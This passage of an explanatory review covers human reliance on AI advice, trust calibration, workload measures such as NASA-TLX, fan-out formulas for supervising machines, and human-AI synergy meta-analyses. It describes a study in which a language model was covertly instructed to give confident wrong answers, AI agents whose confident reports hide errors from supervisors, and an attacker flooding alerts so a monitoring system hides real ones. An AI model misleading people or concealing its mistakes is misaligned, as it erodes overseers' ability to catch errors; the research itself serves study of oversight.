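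A combined score can hide such a trade-off. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was presented. People overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers found no evidence that explanations helped people distinguish correct advice from wrong advice. If an AI system is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will tend to raise the overall score.

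To calculate either score, researchers also need the person's own answer from before they saw the AI's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which asked for one. Outside the laboratory, people often see the AI's suggestion before they have formed an opinion. Committing to an answer first may make them defend it, so the scores could underestimate how readily people follow advice in ordinary use. Researchers also need to know the correct answer, and there may not be one when the advice is personal or moral.

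Researchers use different words for the same behaviour. When a person changes a wrong first answer to the AI's correct one, Schemmer and colleagues call this correct AI reliance. Raees and Papangelis describe another scheme, concerned with how far the technology dominates its user, in which the same change is "beneficial over-reliance". Ten of the 22 studies used the scheme of Schemmer and colleagues, two used the dominance scheme, and the other ten used an older one that leaves out the person's first answer. A reader who compares rates of "over-reliance" across these studies has to check how each one defines the term.

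### Trust over time

Gao and colleagues divide the development of trust into four stages. A driver starts with a general disposition to trust machines. The make of the car and what friends have said about it then shape initial trust. During the drive, trust rises and falls with what the car does. Afterwards, the driver looks back on the journey and may bring a different level of trust to the next one. At every stage, characteristics of the driver, the car and the situation affect trust through the way the driver perceives them. A driver can therefore lose trust in a car that brakes late but safely, even if its software has no fault.

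A trust questionnaire given before the first drive mostly captures disposition and first impressions, while the same questions an hour later also reflect experience with the car. Few researchers track how trust changes throughout this process. Raees and Papangelis found that most studies of appropriate reliance measured each interaction separately and paid little attention to how reliance developed.

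In *Trust calibration through perceptual and predictive information of the external context*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested the Zhejiang group's in-car panel, which shows what an automated car perceives and predicts. Drivers adjusted their trust to the risk of the situation only when the panel provided this information, and the panel did not make driving less safe.

The result supports the idea that trust can change usefully within a single journey. But trust that falls as risk rises is not necessarily well calibrated. Well-calibrated trust matches the car's ability, and a car might perform just as well in heavy traffic as on an empty road. A driver who trusted it less in heavy traffic would then be reacting to the danger and not to the car's ability. If trust is well calibrated, it should change with how often the car makes mistakes. An experimenter could test this by varying the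 rate of mistakes while keeping the traffic the same, then varying the traffic while keeping the rate of mistakes the same.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes an AI assistant that offers supporting explanations when the user's trust is low. It hypothesizes that explanations at those moments will do more to stop people from dismissing good advice than to make them accept bad advice. Such an assistant must estimate trust during the task, so a questionnaire at the end would come too late.

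### Machines that model their trust in people

Gao and colleagues also propose that trust should be mutual. An AI system would monitor a person's condition, behaviour and performance to estimate how far it should trust that person. If the data suggested that a driver was too drowsy to take over safely, a car might stop at the roadside instead of handing back control.

"Trust" has a weaker meaning here, because in Lee and See's definition the one who trusts stands to lose something, and a car has nothing of its own at stake. The car's model predicts how reliably the driver will perform, and engineers can test that prediction like any other. They could record the car's readiness rating for each driver, ask the drivers to take over, and see whether those with high ratings did better.

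A car that underestimated an alert driver's ability to drive might not return control, and one that overestimated a drowsy driver's ability would return it too readily. The prediction may also be least accurate for people who differ from those in the developer's data, such as drivers with an unusual facial expression or a medical condition that affects their movements. Gao and colleagues propose two-way trust, but the panel experiment tested only the driver's trust in the car.

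### Following a language model's wrong answers

Shaw and Nave, at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, studied what people do when a language model confidently gives them a wrong answer. They used puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

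In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven such puzzles alone, and another 238 could consult GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made the model give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation. People opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of the correct answers and 80% of the wrong ones.

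People working alone solved 46% of the puzzles. People with the chat window solved 71% when the model was right and 32% when it was wrong. They rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% among people working alone, although about half of the model's answers were wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and lets it replace their own judgement. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person deliberately hands over part of a task, for example to a calculator, but keeps thinking about the result. Cognitive surrender closely resembles automation bias, but Shaw and Nave also treat the AI as a third system of thought, alongside intuition and deliberation.

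Two further experiments tested how much the pattern changes under time pressure or with payment and feedback. In one, with 485 people, half had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Under this time pressure, regular users of the chat solved 71% of the puzzles when the model was right and 12% when it was wrong. In the other, with 450 people, half earned money for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. When they opened the chat, they rejected 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Part of the improvement had little to do with AI, because payment and feedback also raised their score on a puzzle they had to solve alone, from 42% to 64%.

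The experiments show clearly that wrong advice can make people's answers worse, but not how often people surrender their judgement. Shaw and Nave pooled the cases in which someone consulted the model and it was wrong, and counted every wrong answer that people adopted as surrender, which gave a rate of 73%. But the model's wrong answer was the one that tempts people anyway, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Some participants probably already had the tempting answer in mind when they opened the chat, and the model agreed with it. Others may have read the explanation carefully and found it convincing. Relative self-reliance separates these people from those who had the right answer and abandoned it, but Shaw and Nave could not, because they didn't record a first answer. The difference between 46% and 32% is better evidence of harm, since the researchers assigned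 people to the two groups at random.

The model also made mistakes far more often than a useful assistant would, and the puzzles were designed to mislead. Shaw told PsyPost (*High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*) that the experiments were "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon" and not a full account of everyday use. People who use an assistant at work for months would have more chances to learn where it goes wrong, although they might also check it less if it rarely made mistakes.

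### Is trust the wrong target?

Raees and Papangelis argue that measuring trust doesn't show whether people rely on AI appropriately. People may give high ratings to a system that usually agrees with them, without judging whether its advice is sound. An organisation that aims for higher trust might then increase reliance on bad advice as well as good. On this view, researchers should measure what people do with correct and incorrect advice, and treat trust ratings as background information.

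In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who scored one standard deviation higher on the three trust items had about 3.5 times the odds of following the model's wrong answers. Someone who would otherwise follow half of them would then follow about 78%. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 64% to 87%, but trust was clearly related to this error, the one that matters most for safety. People with higher trust also opened the chat more often. The two reliance scores would not capture this difference, because they only measure what people do after seeing the advice.

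However, participants filled in the trust questionnaire after solving the puzzles. Someone who had just followed the model seven times may have reported trusting it partly for that reason, so the result can't show that trust caused the reliance. Researchers could ask about trust before the first puzzle, or vary it by showing people different track records for the same model and see whether they respond differently to wrong advice.

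The criticism applies most strongly to average trust, which a company can raise through advertising without improving its product. Lee and See were concerned with calibration, and average trust is a poor measure of it. To measure calibration, researchers could ask people to rate their trust in the AI on every case and compare the ratings with how often the AI is right on cases of that kind. If people gave the same ratings to easy cases and to cases where the AI often fails, their trust would be badly calibrated, even if they had not yet followed any wrong advice.

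Behaviour is better evidence than trust ratings of whether an AI system is safe to use, because a doctor who acts on wrong advice can harm a patient whatever the doctor thinks of the system. Trust ratings are more useful for explaining why people acted as they did. If nurses ignore a correct alarm, the hospital needs to know whether they distrusted it, didn't notice it or had no time to respond, because each cause calls for a different change.

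The behavioural evidence is also limited because few people in these experiments were doing their own jobs. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, often recruited online, and seven studies used a simulated AI. A nurse who has worked with the same alarm for two years has seen it fail, knows what can happen when a warning is missed and may have colleagues to consult. Researchers can't assume that her reliance scores would resemble those of someone judging hotel reviews for a small payment.

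## How is the workload of supervising AI measured?

A nurse who ignores a correct alarm may trust it completely but be too busy to respond. To tell whether she was too busy, researchers have to measure her mental workload, the share of her limited mental capacity that her work takes up. They can't observe workload directly, so they ask people to rate how demanding the work was, give them a second task to see how much capacity they have to spare, or record signals from the body. Robotics researchers have also developed formulas for how many machines one person can supervise.

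### The NASA Task Load Index

The best-known workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which NASA researchers developed in the 1980s. *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* (Hart and Staveland, 1988) drew on 16 experiments, from simple mental tasks to simulated flight, in which people rated ten factors related to workload. An earlier version had nine scales, and the final version has six. According to NASA's manual, the developers thought nine were too many for use in a simulator or at work, and they found that some, including fatigue, were irrelevant to workload.

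Suppose an employee spends an hour checking letters that an AI system has drafted, and then fills in the questionnaire:

| Scale | What she rates | Rating | Weight | Weight × rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking and perceiving the task required | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure she felt | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Effort | How hard she had to work | 60 | 3 | 180 |
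| Frustration | How irritated, stressed or discouraged she felt | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| Performance | How well she thinks she did, from good (0) to poor (100) | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity the task required | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **15** | **1,000** |

The weights come from a separate step. Six scales make 15 possible pairs, and for each pair she chooses the one that contributed more to the workload of this task. A scale's weight is the number of times she chose it, from 0 to 5, so the weights always add up to 15. The overall score is:

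workload = sum of (weight × rating) ÷ 15

Her score is therefore 1,000 ÷ 15, or 66.7. A simple average of her six ratings would be only 51.7, because physical demand, which hardly matters in this job, would count as much as mental demand.

The weights depend on the task as well as the person. Under NASA's manual, researchers can reuse them for several versions of one task but should collect a new set when the task is clearly different. If the employee later supervised a warehouse robot, she would have to compare the pairs again.

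Many researchers skip the weights. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) attributes this to the time weighting takes and to studies in which weighted and unweighted scores correlated highly. A high correlation means that the two versions rank people or tasks similarly, but the scores can differ, as they do by 15 points in the example. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, surveyed 550 studies that used or reviewed the index. Hart concluded that "it seems you can take your pick", because in the 29 studies that compared the two versions, the unweighted one was sometimes more sensitive to changes in the task, sometimes less and sometimes equally sensitive.

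The weighting is also flawed. *Weight watchers* points out that anyone whose comparisons of the pairs are consistent ends up with the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The most important scale therefore always counts for a third of the score, and no two scales can have equal weight. Even if the employee thought mental demand was almost the whole burden, her score would be 66.7, though 80 would describe her experience better.

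### What a workload score means

Her employer can't tell from a score of 66.7 whether she has too much to do. Hart wrote that researchers were a long way from defining a "redline", a score above which workload is too high in any job. People also rate a task partly by comparison with what they have just done, so an hour of checking letters may seem easier after a chaotic morning than after a quiet one. The index is more useful for comparing two ways of doing the same work under the same conditions.

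Even those comparisons depend on the index measuring what researchers think it does. In *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) examined this assumption for human-computer interaction research. They reviewed papers from the field's CHI conference and found widespread problems in how researchers gave people the questionnaire and analysed the answers. They then ran an experiment comparing the index with the Multiple Resources Questionnaire, which covers demands on separate capacities such as short-term memory and hearing. They found little evidence that the results of the two questionnaires agreed or that either questionnaire detected the differences that researchers in this field care about.

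Workload is hard to measure partly because researchers don't agree on what it is. Babaei and colleagues cite a review that found 68 definitions, some based on the demands of the task, others on the person's effort or performance. They also describe a deeper disagreement about whether workload is a real state behind all the measures or only a convenient name for what one questionnaire measures. If it is a real state, questionnaires and bodily signals should rise and fall together, and their failure to do so is evidence against at least some of them. If it is only a name, the measures needn't agree, but then a score on one scale can't confirm a result on another.

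Hart took a more favourable view of the evidence. Critics had complained that ratings on the six scales tend to rise and fall together, and she thought this was because all six measure some aspect of the same thing. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) also describes four decades of independent evaluations as supporting the index's reliability and sensitivity. But much of the work Hart surveyed came from aviation and other operational settings, so it can't show whether the index works for someone reading AI-written text.

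According to the HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), an expert check of questionnaires used in research on people and robots, the TLX's developers reported a test of validity but no measure of reliability and no test of whether the six scales form a single factor. Taylor's *Tipping the Scales* mentions criticism of inconsistent scale designs and rounding.

*Synthetic TLX* proposes using AI agents to simulate people and forecast their workload scores before anyone does the task. An employer could use these forecasts to plan staffing before introducing an AI system. Even a perfect forecast would only predict people's questionnaire answers, so it would carry over any faults in the index.

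### Secondary tasks

Instead of relying on ratings, researchers can measure workload with a secondary-task study, in which participants do the main job and turn to a second task, such as puzzles, whenever they can. The more of the second task they complete, the more capacity the main job presumably left them.

*Plan or not* (2014) used this method in a simulated search-and-rescue mission carried out by a person and a remote robot. Some participants worked with a robot that could make its own plans, and others with one that could not. In their spare time they solved puzzles, and they lost half the value of a question for a wrong answer, to discourage guessing. The researchers also recorded robot attention demand, the percentage of a participant's time spent interacting with the robot. Both puzzle measures and attention demand differed significantly between the two kinds of robot. The study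 estimated that one person could manage 2.30 robots with planning and 1.66 without, which implies that the planning robot took up about 43% of a person's time and the other about 60%.

A second task can give a misleading measure of workload if it draws on different capacities from the main one. Listening for a tone, for example, may reveal little about the load of reading an AI agent's report. The second task also takes attention away from the supervision that researchers want to study. A participant who solves many puzzles while supervising an AI system may find supervision easy, or may have stopped supervising. Researchers can tell the difference only by planting errors in the AI's work and counting how many the participant catches.

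### Heart, pupils and brain

The sensors that researchers use to study trust can also pick up signs of workload. When a task gets harder, the heart usually beats faster and at more regular intervals, and the pupils widen. Neuroergonomists look for changes in the brain's electrical rhythms. *Capturing mental workload through physiological sensors in human–robot collaboration* (Pereira, Sigcha and colleagues, 2025) reviews research that applies these kinds of sensors to people working with robots.

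These signals are as ambiguous for workload as they are for trust. Dim light also widens the pupils, and blinking or clenching the jaw can disturb a brain recording. Combining several signals helps, and Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite a laboratory accuracy of more than 90% for such combined estimates. But those estimates required eye trackers and sensors on the body, which they consider unacceptable for submarine crews on watch. A system that recognised high workload in the laboratory would also need testing at work, where people move about and talk to each other.

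Different workload measures often disagree. Hart notes that workload ratings may or may not change with performance, since people can keep up their performance by trying harder. Suppose two employees each catch nine of ten planted errors, but one rates the workload at 30 and the other at 80. A manager who looked only at performance would treat them alike, although the second may not be able to keep it up all afternoon. *A Survey on Measuring Cognitive Workload in Human-Computer Interaction* notes that the field lacks a systematic way to choose a measure, which makes studies harder to reproduce. Researchers studying AI supervision would do best to record both ratings and detected errors, because each can reveal a problem the other misses.

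### How many machines can one person supervise?

In robotics, "fan-out" is the number of robots that one person can control at once. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) estimates it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time is how long a person then needs to restore that performance.

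number of robots = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If each robot can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention, one person can attend to five other robots while the first one works, for a total of six (20 ÷ 4 + 1).

Six robots is the maximum, because each robot's cycle lasts 24 minutes and six interactions of 4 minutes fill it completely, leaving the person no free time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which operators performed much worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Under a 70% limit, the person should have only four robots, which would keep them busy 67% of the time. A fifth would raise this to 83%.

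Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), used a slightly different formula, dividing activity time, during which a robot makes progress, by interaction time. If the robot keeps working while the person deals with it, as a car does while someone steers it, the two formulas give the same answer. If it stands still during the 4 minutes of interaction, Olsen and Wood's formula gives 5, because on average five robots are working while the person attends to the sixth. Anyone comparing published figures has to check which formula the researchers used.

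Olsen and Wood switched to activity time because neglect time was hard to measure. They had placed simulated robots at random and timed how long each ran before getting stuck, but people left the robots alone for less time than that. People saw trouble coming and stepped in early, or gave the robots short tasks because they didn't trust them with long ones. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), a dissertation, similarly argues that the older models are too optimistic because neglect time mixes what the robot can do with how the person behaves. It proposes measuring the two separately.

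Olsen and Wood split interaction time into choosing which robot needs attention, remembering what it was doing, solving its problem and giving it a command. Choosing and remembering take longer as the number of robots grows, so interaction time measured with one robot underestimates the work of supervising ten.

### When machines have to wait

Cummings and Mitchell extended the formula to include waiting:

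number of machines = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each request in the example waits 4 minutes before the person responds, the result falls from 6 to 3.5 (20 ÷ (4 + 4) + 1), or three whole robots. A robot may wait because the person is busy with another one or hasn't noticed a problem. It also waits while the person works out what to do, but interaction time already includes that.

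Cummings and Mitchell tested how much waiting matters in a study of 12 people, most of them with military or piloting experience. Each person supervised four simulated drones on a mission to attack air defences, in one half-hour session with seven events that required a new plan and another with 13. Each had one of four levels of computer support. The lowest showed the schedule as a table, and the next showed it as a coloured timeline. The third also warned of busy periods ahead and suggested changes. The highest armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

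Unnoticed problems caused 63% of the waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. Drones waited an average of about 264 seconds when a problem went unnoticed, compared with 35 seconds in a queue and 82 seconds while the operator dealt with them. Including all this waiting lowered the estimated number of drones per person by 36% to 67% in the busier session. The reduction was 36% even with the most automated version, which should have left operators with little to do except watch for problems.

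The version that warned of busy periods was meant to reduce operators' workload, but it gave them another task. They became absorbed in improving the schedule that the computer had flagged and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the experiment is stronger evidence that unnoticed problems matter than that one kind of support works better than another.

The extended formula counts some of the operator's time twice. While a drone waits in a queue, the operator is working on another drone, and the formula already counts that work as interaction time. Adding the waiting time to the denominator counts the same period again. Unnoticed problems don't cause this double counting, because Cummings and Mitchell recorded them only when the operator was doing nothing else. How much a queue matters also depends on the machine, since waiting is safe for a parked robot but not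 for a drone flying toward a missile battery.

Machines can ask for help with problems the operator might otherwise miss. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) describes robots that detect their own difficulties and send the operator a request. Requests from a large team can overwhelm the operator, so the robots also decide whether to join the queue or try to manage alone. They weigh the time they would spend waiting against the consequences of failing without help.

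*Reverse to Advance* (2026) suggests that one person could supervise many robots if each seldom needed help. It measured how long a single robot ran and how much human intervention it needed while learning four tasks. In the least demanding task, the person intervened for 21 seconds in about 41 minutes. Someone supervising ten such robots at once would be busy for an estimated 8.5% of the time on that task and 30.8% on the most demanding one. But ten robots were never run together, and these averages don't show how often several would need help at the same time. A supervisor who also had to watch for trouble would be busier than these estimates.

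### When an AI agent doesn't report its errors

The fan-out formulas rest on assumptions that often fail for AI agents. A robot stuck against a wall has visibly stopped working, so its neglect time has a clear end. An agent that misreads a contract may still finish its report on time and give no sign of a problem, so the supervisor can't tell from its running time how long it worked correctly.

Interaction time then depends on how carefully the supervisor checks. Suppose an agent works for 20 minutes and delivers a report. The original formula gives six agents if the supervisor skims the report in 4 minutes, but only two if the supervisor takes 20 minutes to check it properly. A company that judged its staff by the number of agents each one ran would reward them for checking less, and it would see the harm only when somebody found the errors.

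Cummings and Mitchell's extension can partly account for hidden errors by counting the time they go unnoticed as waiting time. If one report in ten contained an error that nobody noticed for an hour, the average wait would be 6 minutes per report, and the formula would give 20 ÷ (4 + 6) + 1 = 3 agents. However, the company would have to check at least a sample of reports carefully to learn how often hidden errors occur and how long they last. The average wait also doesn't measure how much damage an error does before someone notices it.

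Crandall and colleagues also assumed that one robot's performance didn't affect another's. But agents working on the same program or business plan often build on each other's results. If the first agent gets a customer's address wrong, five others may prepare documents with the same mistake. An early check might then save far more time than the formula implies, because a late one could mean redoing all six agents' work.

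The formula also assumes that the person's attention restores performance. A supervisor who frees a robot can see it move off, but one who tells an AI agent to fix a calculation may receive a confidently worded new version with a different mistake. The supervisor must then check again, and interaction time has no natural limit.

### Too many alerts to read

People who monitor computer networks for attacks already face more machine output than they can read. According to 2023 figures from the security company Vectra AI, cited by Conklin and colleagues, security teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, can't deal with 67% of them, and report that 83% are false alarms. Even if the figures are only roughly right, several hundred genuine alerts a day are mixed in with thousands of false ones. Conklin and colleagues also cite studies of a similar problem in hospitals, where intensive-care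 nurses faced up to 350 alarms per bed per day, and 85% to 99.4% of clinical alarms were invalid. People learn to ignore kinds of alert that have almost always been false, which saves effort but means they may miss a real one.

An AI system that investigates alerts can give its supervisor more to read by producing a reasoning trace, a step-by-step justification of why it classified an event as suspicious. Conklin and colleagues propose a way to decide which traces should be reviewed by a submarine sailor who monitors a network of nearly a thousand devices alongside other duties. Existing systems usually send people the riskiest cases or those the AI is least certain about. Conklin and colleagues would also base the selection on the sailor's spare capacity.

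The system would estimate the sailor's workload from the submarine's situation, without sensors on the body. More than 15 nearby vessels on the tracking display would count as high workload, as would three manoeuvres within an hour. When the sailor had time, the system would ask for full checks of more traces. When the sailor was under pressure, it would handle minor cases itself and show only the riskiest steps of the serious ones. It would estimate the submarine's exposure to attack separately, so that a busy moment wouldn't automatically hide a dangerous alert.

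The researchers have not tested this design with sailors, and they describe its central claim, that conditions on board predict how well people review alerts, as a hypothesis. Their list of rules excludes some signals that an attacker might influence, such as the volume of alerts unrelated to cybersecurity, but elsewhere they include alert volume in the estimate of the sailor's capacity. An attacker could then send many trivial alerts to make the sailor appear overloaded, which would cause the system to hide more alerts.

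Researchers could test the hypothesis in a simulator by planting the same errors in reasoning traces during busy and quiet periods. The extra estimate would be useful if sailors missed more errors in busy periods and the submarine's situation predicted the misses better than the AI's own uncertainty did. Conklin and colleagues accept that otherwise their contribution would amount to only the usual selection by risk.

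### Less work or different work?

When an AI agent takes over a task, the time the person saves is easy to see, but the new work is often spread through the day in small pieces. Suppose an employee used to spend four hours a day writing 12 reports, at 20 minutes each. Agents now write them. For each report, she spends 2 minutes giving instructions, 2 minutes recalling what the report is about when she returns to it, and 8 minutes checking it. Three reports a day contain errors that take her another 20 minutes each to correct. The new work adds up to 204 minutes, so she saves only 36 minutes a day.

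Her workload may have gone up at the same time. Checking 12 unfamiliar texts may take more concentration than writing them, and her 36 minutes of waiting for agents may be split into gaps too short to use for anything else. Her hours alone would show an improvement, but a workload rating at the end of the day might show the opposite. To find out which part of the job had become harder, her employer could record the time she spent instructing, checking, switching, correcting and waiting, and ask her to rate her workload after each kind of work.

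Researchers at Microsoft and Imperial College London expect such hidden work to become a problem. In their *Occupational Medicine* article, which The News International covers in *AI at work may create new psychological demands for employees, study warns*, they expect employees to have to manage several AI agents and to find false output harder to spot as it becomes more convincing, which could increase stress. They advise employers to measure the demands of supervising AI and include them in job descriptions. The news report gives no measurements of the extra work.

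Some experimental evidence suggests that supervision feels harder with more machines. In *From One to Many* (2024), people who interacted with part of a robot swarm found the task harder and felt more emotional arousal when more robots were active, and the added difficulty was particularly marked in longer sessions. The researchers conclude that a system could adjust both difficulty and arousal by switching some robots off. An employer could likewise limit how many AI agents one person runs at a time. But robots moving in view are easier to follow than agents producing documents, so the result doesn't show what that limit should be.

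### Too little to do

Supervisors can also have too little to do. In EASA's simulator experiment on solo cruising, most crews reported high fatigue despite a comfortable workload. NASA's index has no fatigue scale, so a researcher who relied on it alone could miss this fatigue.

Boredom can also produce a high score. Hart notes that people may find it very demanding to watch for rare events, even though the task seems to require little of them. Suppose two supervisors of AI agents give these ratings:

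| Scale | Busy supervisor | Bored supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 50 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 10 |
| Temporal demand | 90 | 10 |
| Performance | 40 | 70 |
| Effort | 70 | 90 |
| Frustration | 40 | 100 |
| **Unweighted average** | **55** | **55** |

The two supervisors have the same average, but the busy one needs fewer agents or more time, while fewer agents would make the bored one more bored. If researchers publish only the average, an employer can't tell which remedy to choose.

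*Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) presents a mathematical model of an operator who examines information from robots. The operator responds fastest when busy for an intermediate share of the time, and more slowly when busier or less busy than that. The model schedules rest periods to keep an overworked operator close to the best level. Rest wouldn't help an operator who has too little to do, so a system would have to give that person more work.

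For supervisors of AI, that work could be extra checking. In Conklin and colleagues' design, sailors would review more traces themselves in quiet periods, which the researchers expect would preserve the sailors' skill. The system would also regularly send them cases it could have handled alone, to discourage them from approving its decisions automatically. A company could mix reports with known errors into these cases and record how many of the errors its supervisors caught. If they caught fewer as a quiet shift went on, the company could shorten the shift or give them more to check.

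## Do people and AI perform better together?

Giving supervisors more AI reports to check may make their shifts less dull, but the company pays for the checking and will want to know whether it improves the results. Researchers can find out by measuring the performance of people alone, the AI alone and both together. They can use the same comparison to test Xu, Gao and Ge's claim that good cooperation matters as well as individual skill.

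*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of success: human augmentation, where the pair does better than the person alone, and synergy, where it does better than either the person or the AI alone. The doctor reading X-rays was right in 70 cases alone and in 79 with an AI system that was right in 80 by itself, so the pair achieved augmentation but not synergy.

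A person can achieve augmentation by copying a more accurate machine. Steyvers and Kumar (2024) point out in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that it is then unclear why a person should take part at all, unless law or ethics requires it. Only synergy shows that each partner contributed something the other lacked. Augmentation is still a useful measure where the law doesn't allow the AI to decide alone.

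Many researchers call synergy "complementarity". In *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) define it as a joint result better than either partner would get alone. They want to optimise it over a whole series of interactions. A programmer who accepts an AI assistant's code without reading it may finish today's task sooner but leave a program that is hard to maintain.

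### Different mistakes, and a way to choose

Synergy on tasks with a correct answer requires the person and the AI to make mistakes on different cases. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, call the share of cases in which the person is right and the AI wrong the "opportunity", and the share in which the reverse is true the "risk". Someone who picked the correct answer whenever either partner had it would score:

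perfect selection = AI's accuracy + opportunity

Always choosing the correct answer when either partner has it would beat the better partner by the opportunity or the risk, whichever is smaller. With the X-rays, the opportunity was 12% and the risk 22%, so perfect selection would have been right 92% of the time, 12 points above the AI. If the doctor had been right only where the AI was also right, choosing between their answers could not have improved on the AI. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that human and machine judgements may overlap in this way when both rely on the same literature, data or conventional assumptions.

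When the person and the AI disagree, someone or some rule must also be able to tell which answer to follow. Confidence can help only if both are usually more confident when they are right. When the AI is more accurate, a person with the final say produces synergy only if they correct more of its errors than they introduce.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons. They expressed each comparison as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, so that they could pool results measured on different scales.

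| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| … in tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| … in tasks of creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| … where the person was stronger alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| … where the AI was stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

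AI usually helped people, but on average the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. Results differed most between experiments in which the person was better alone and those in which the AI was. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a study by Cabrera and colleagues. The AI was right 73% of the time on both. People judging hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following the AI. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong.

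The bird result supports part of what Xu, Gao and Ge expect, since 90 is higher than any average of 73 and 81. But it doesn't isolate the quality of the cooperation, because people's skill also differed between the two tasks.

The positive average for creative tasks is based on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, although the difference from decision tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think that writing or drawing may suit a pair because the person can supply the idea and the AI can fill in the routine detail. But in more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave advice and the person made the final decision, so the meta-analysis mainly tests that arrangement. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to each partner in advance. Their average was positive but too uncertain to count as evidence of synergy.

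The overall average is also a poor guide to any particular job. About 98% of the variation between results came from something other than sampling error. Most of the systems were classifiers, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cautions that the results may not describe work with current language models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall loss or gain. Using the higher of the two solo scores as the baseline also puts the pair at a slight disadvantage. If the person and the AI are about equally good, chance decides which scores higher in a given experiment, and the higher score is more likely to be an overestimate.

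Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. A typical study had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only 10 of the 74 studies provided such feedback. The human–AI pair did worse than the better partner alone when people received explanations without feedback (*g* = −0.31). When they received both, the average effect was positive (+0.30), but its interval included zero.

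None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain this pattern. But the pattern fits Shaw and Nave's finding that payment and feedback helped people reject a language model's wrong answers. It also suggests that a worker who learns the outcome of each case might do better with the same AI than someone in a half-hour experiment.

### Newer models, similar results

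*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers and extract the data. It covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (*g* = −0.35). Removing eight outlying experiments shrank the second effect to −0.20.

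The second result is less certain than the size of the collection suggests. Only 171 of the comparisons, from 54 experiments, included the AI working alone. The researchers checked the automated pipeline themselves, on just 30 papers at each step. Still, the studies hardly overlap with those in the 2024 analysis, so the agreement between the two analyses is informative. In the newer analysis, results were better where people and AI divided the work, as Xu, Gao and Ge would expect, but those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

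Combining people's answers with a model's barely improved accuracy in one 2026 experiment. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) gave questions on facts, long documents and deception to more than 420 people and to OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. On the test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer of a group of people was right 49.9% of the time. A rule that chose between the two answers by confidence was right 69.3% of the time. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of questions. The model was also about as confident when wrong as when right, so its confidence was little help in deciding when to consult people.

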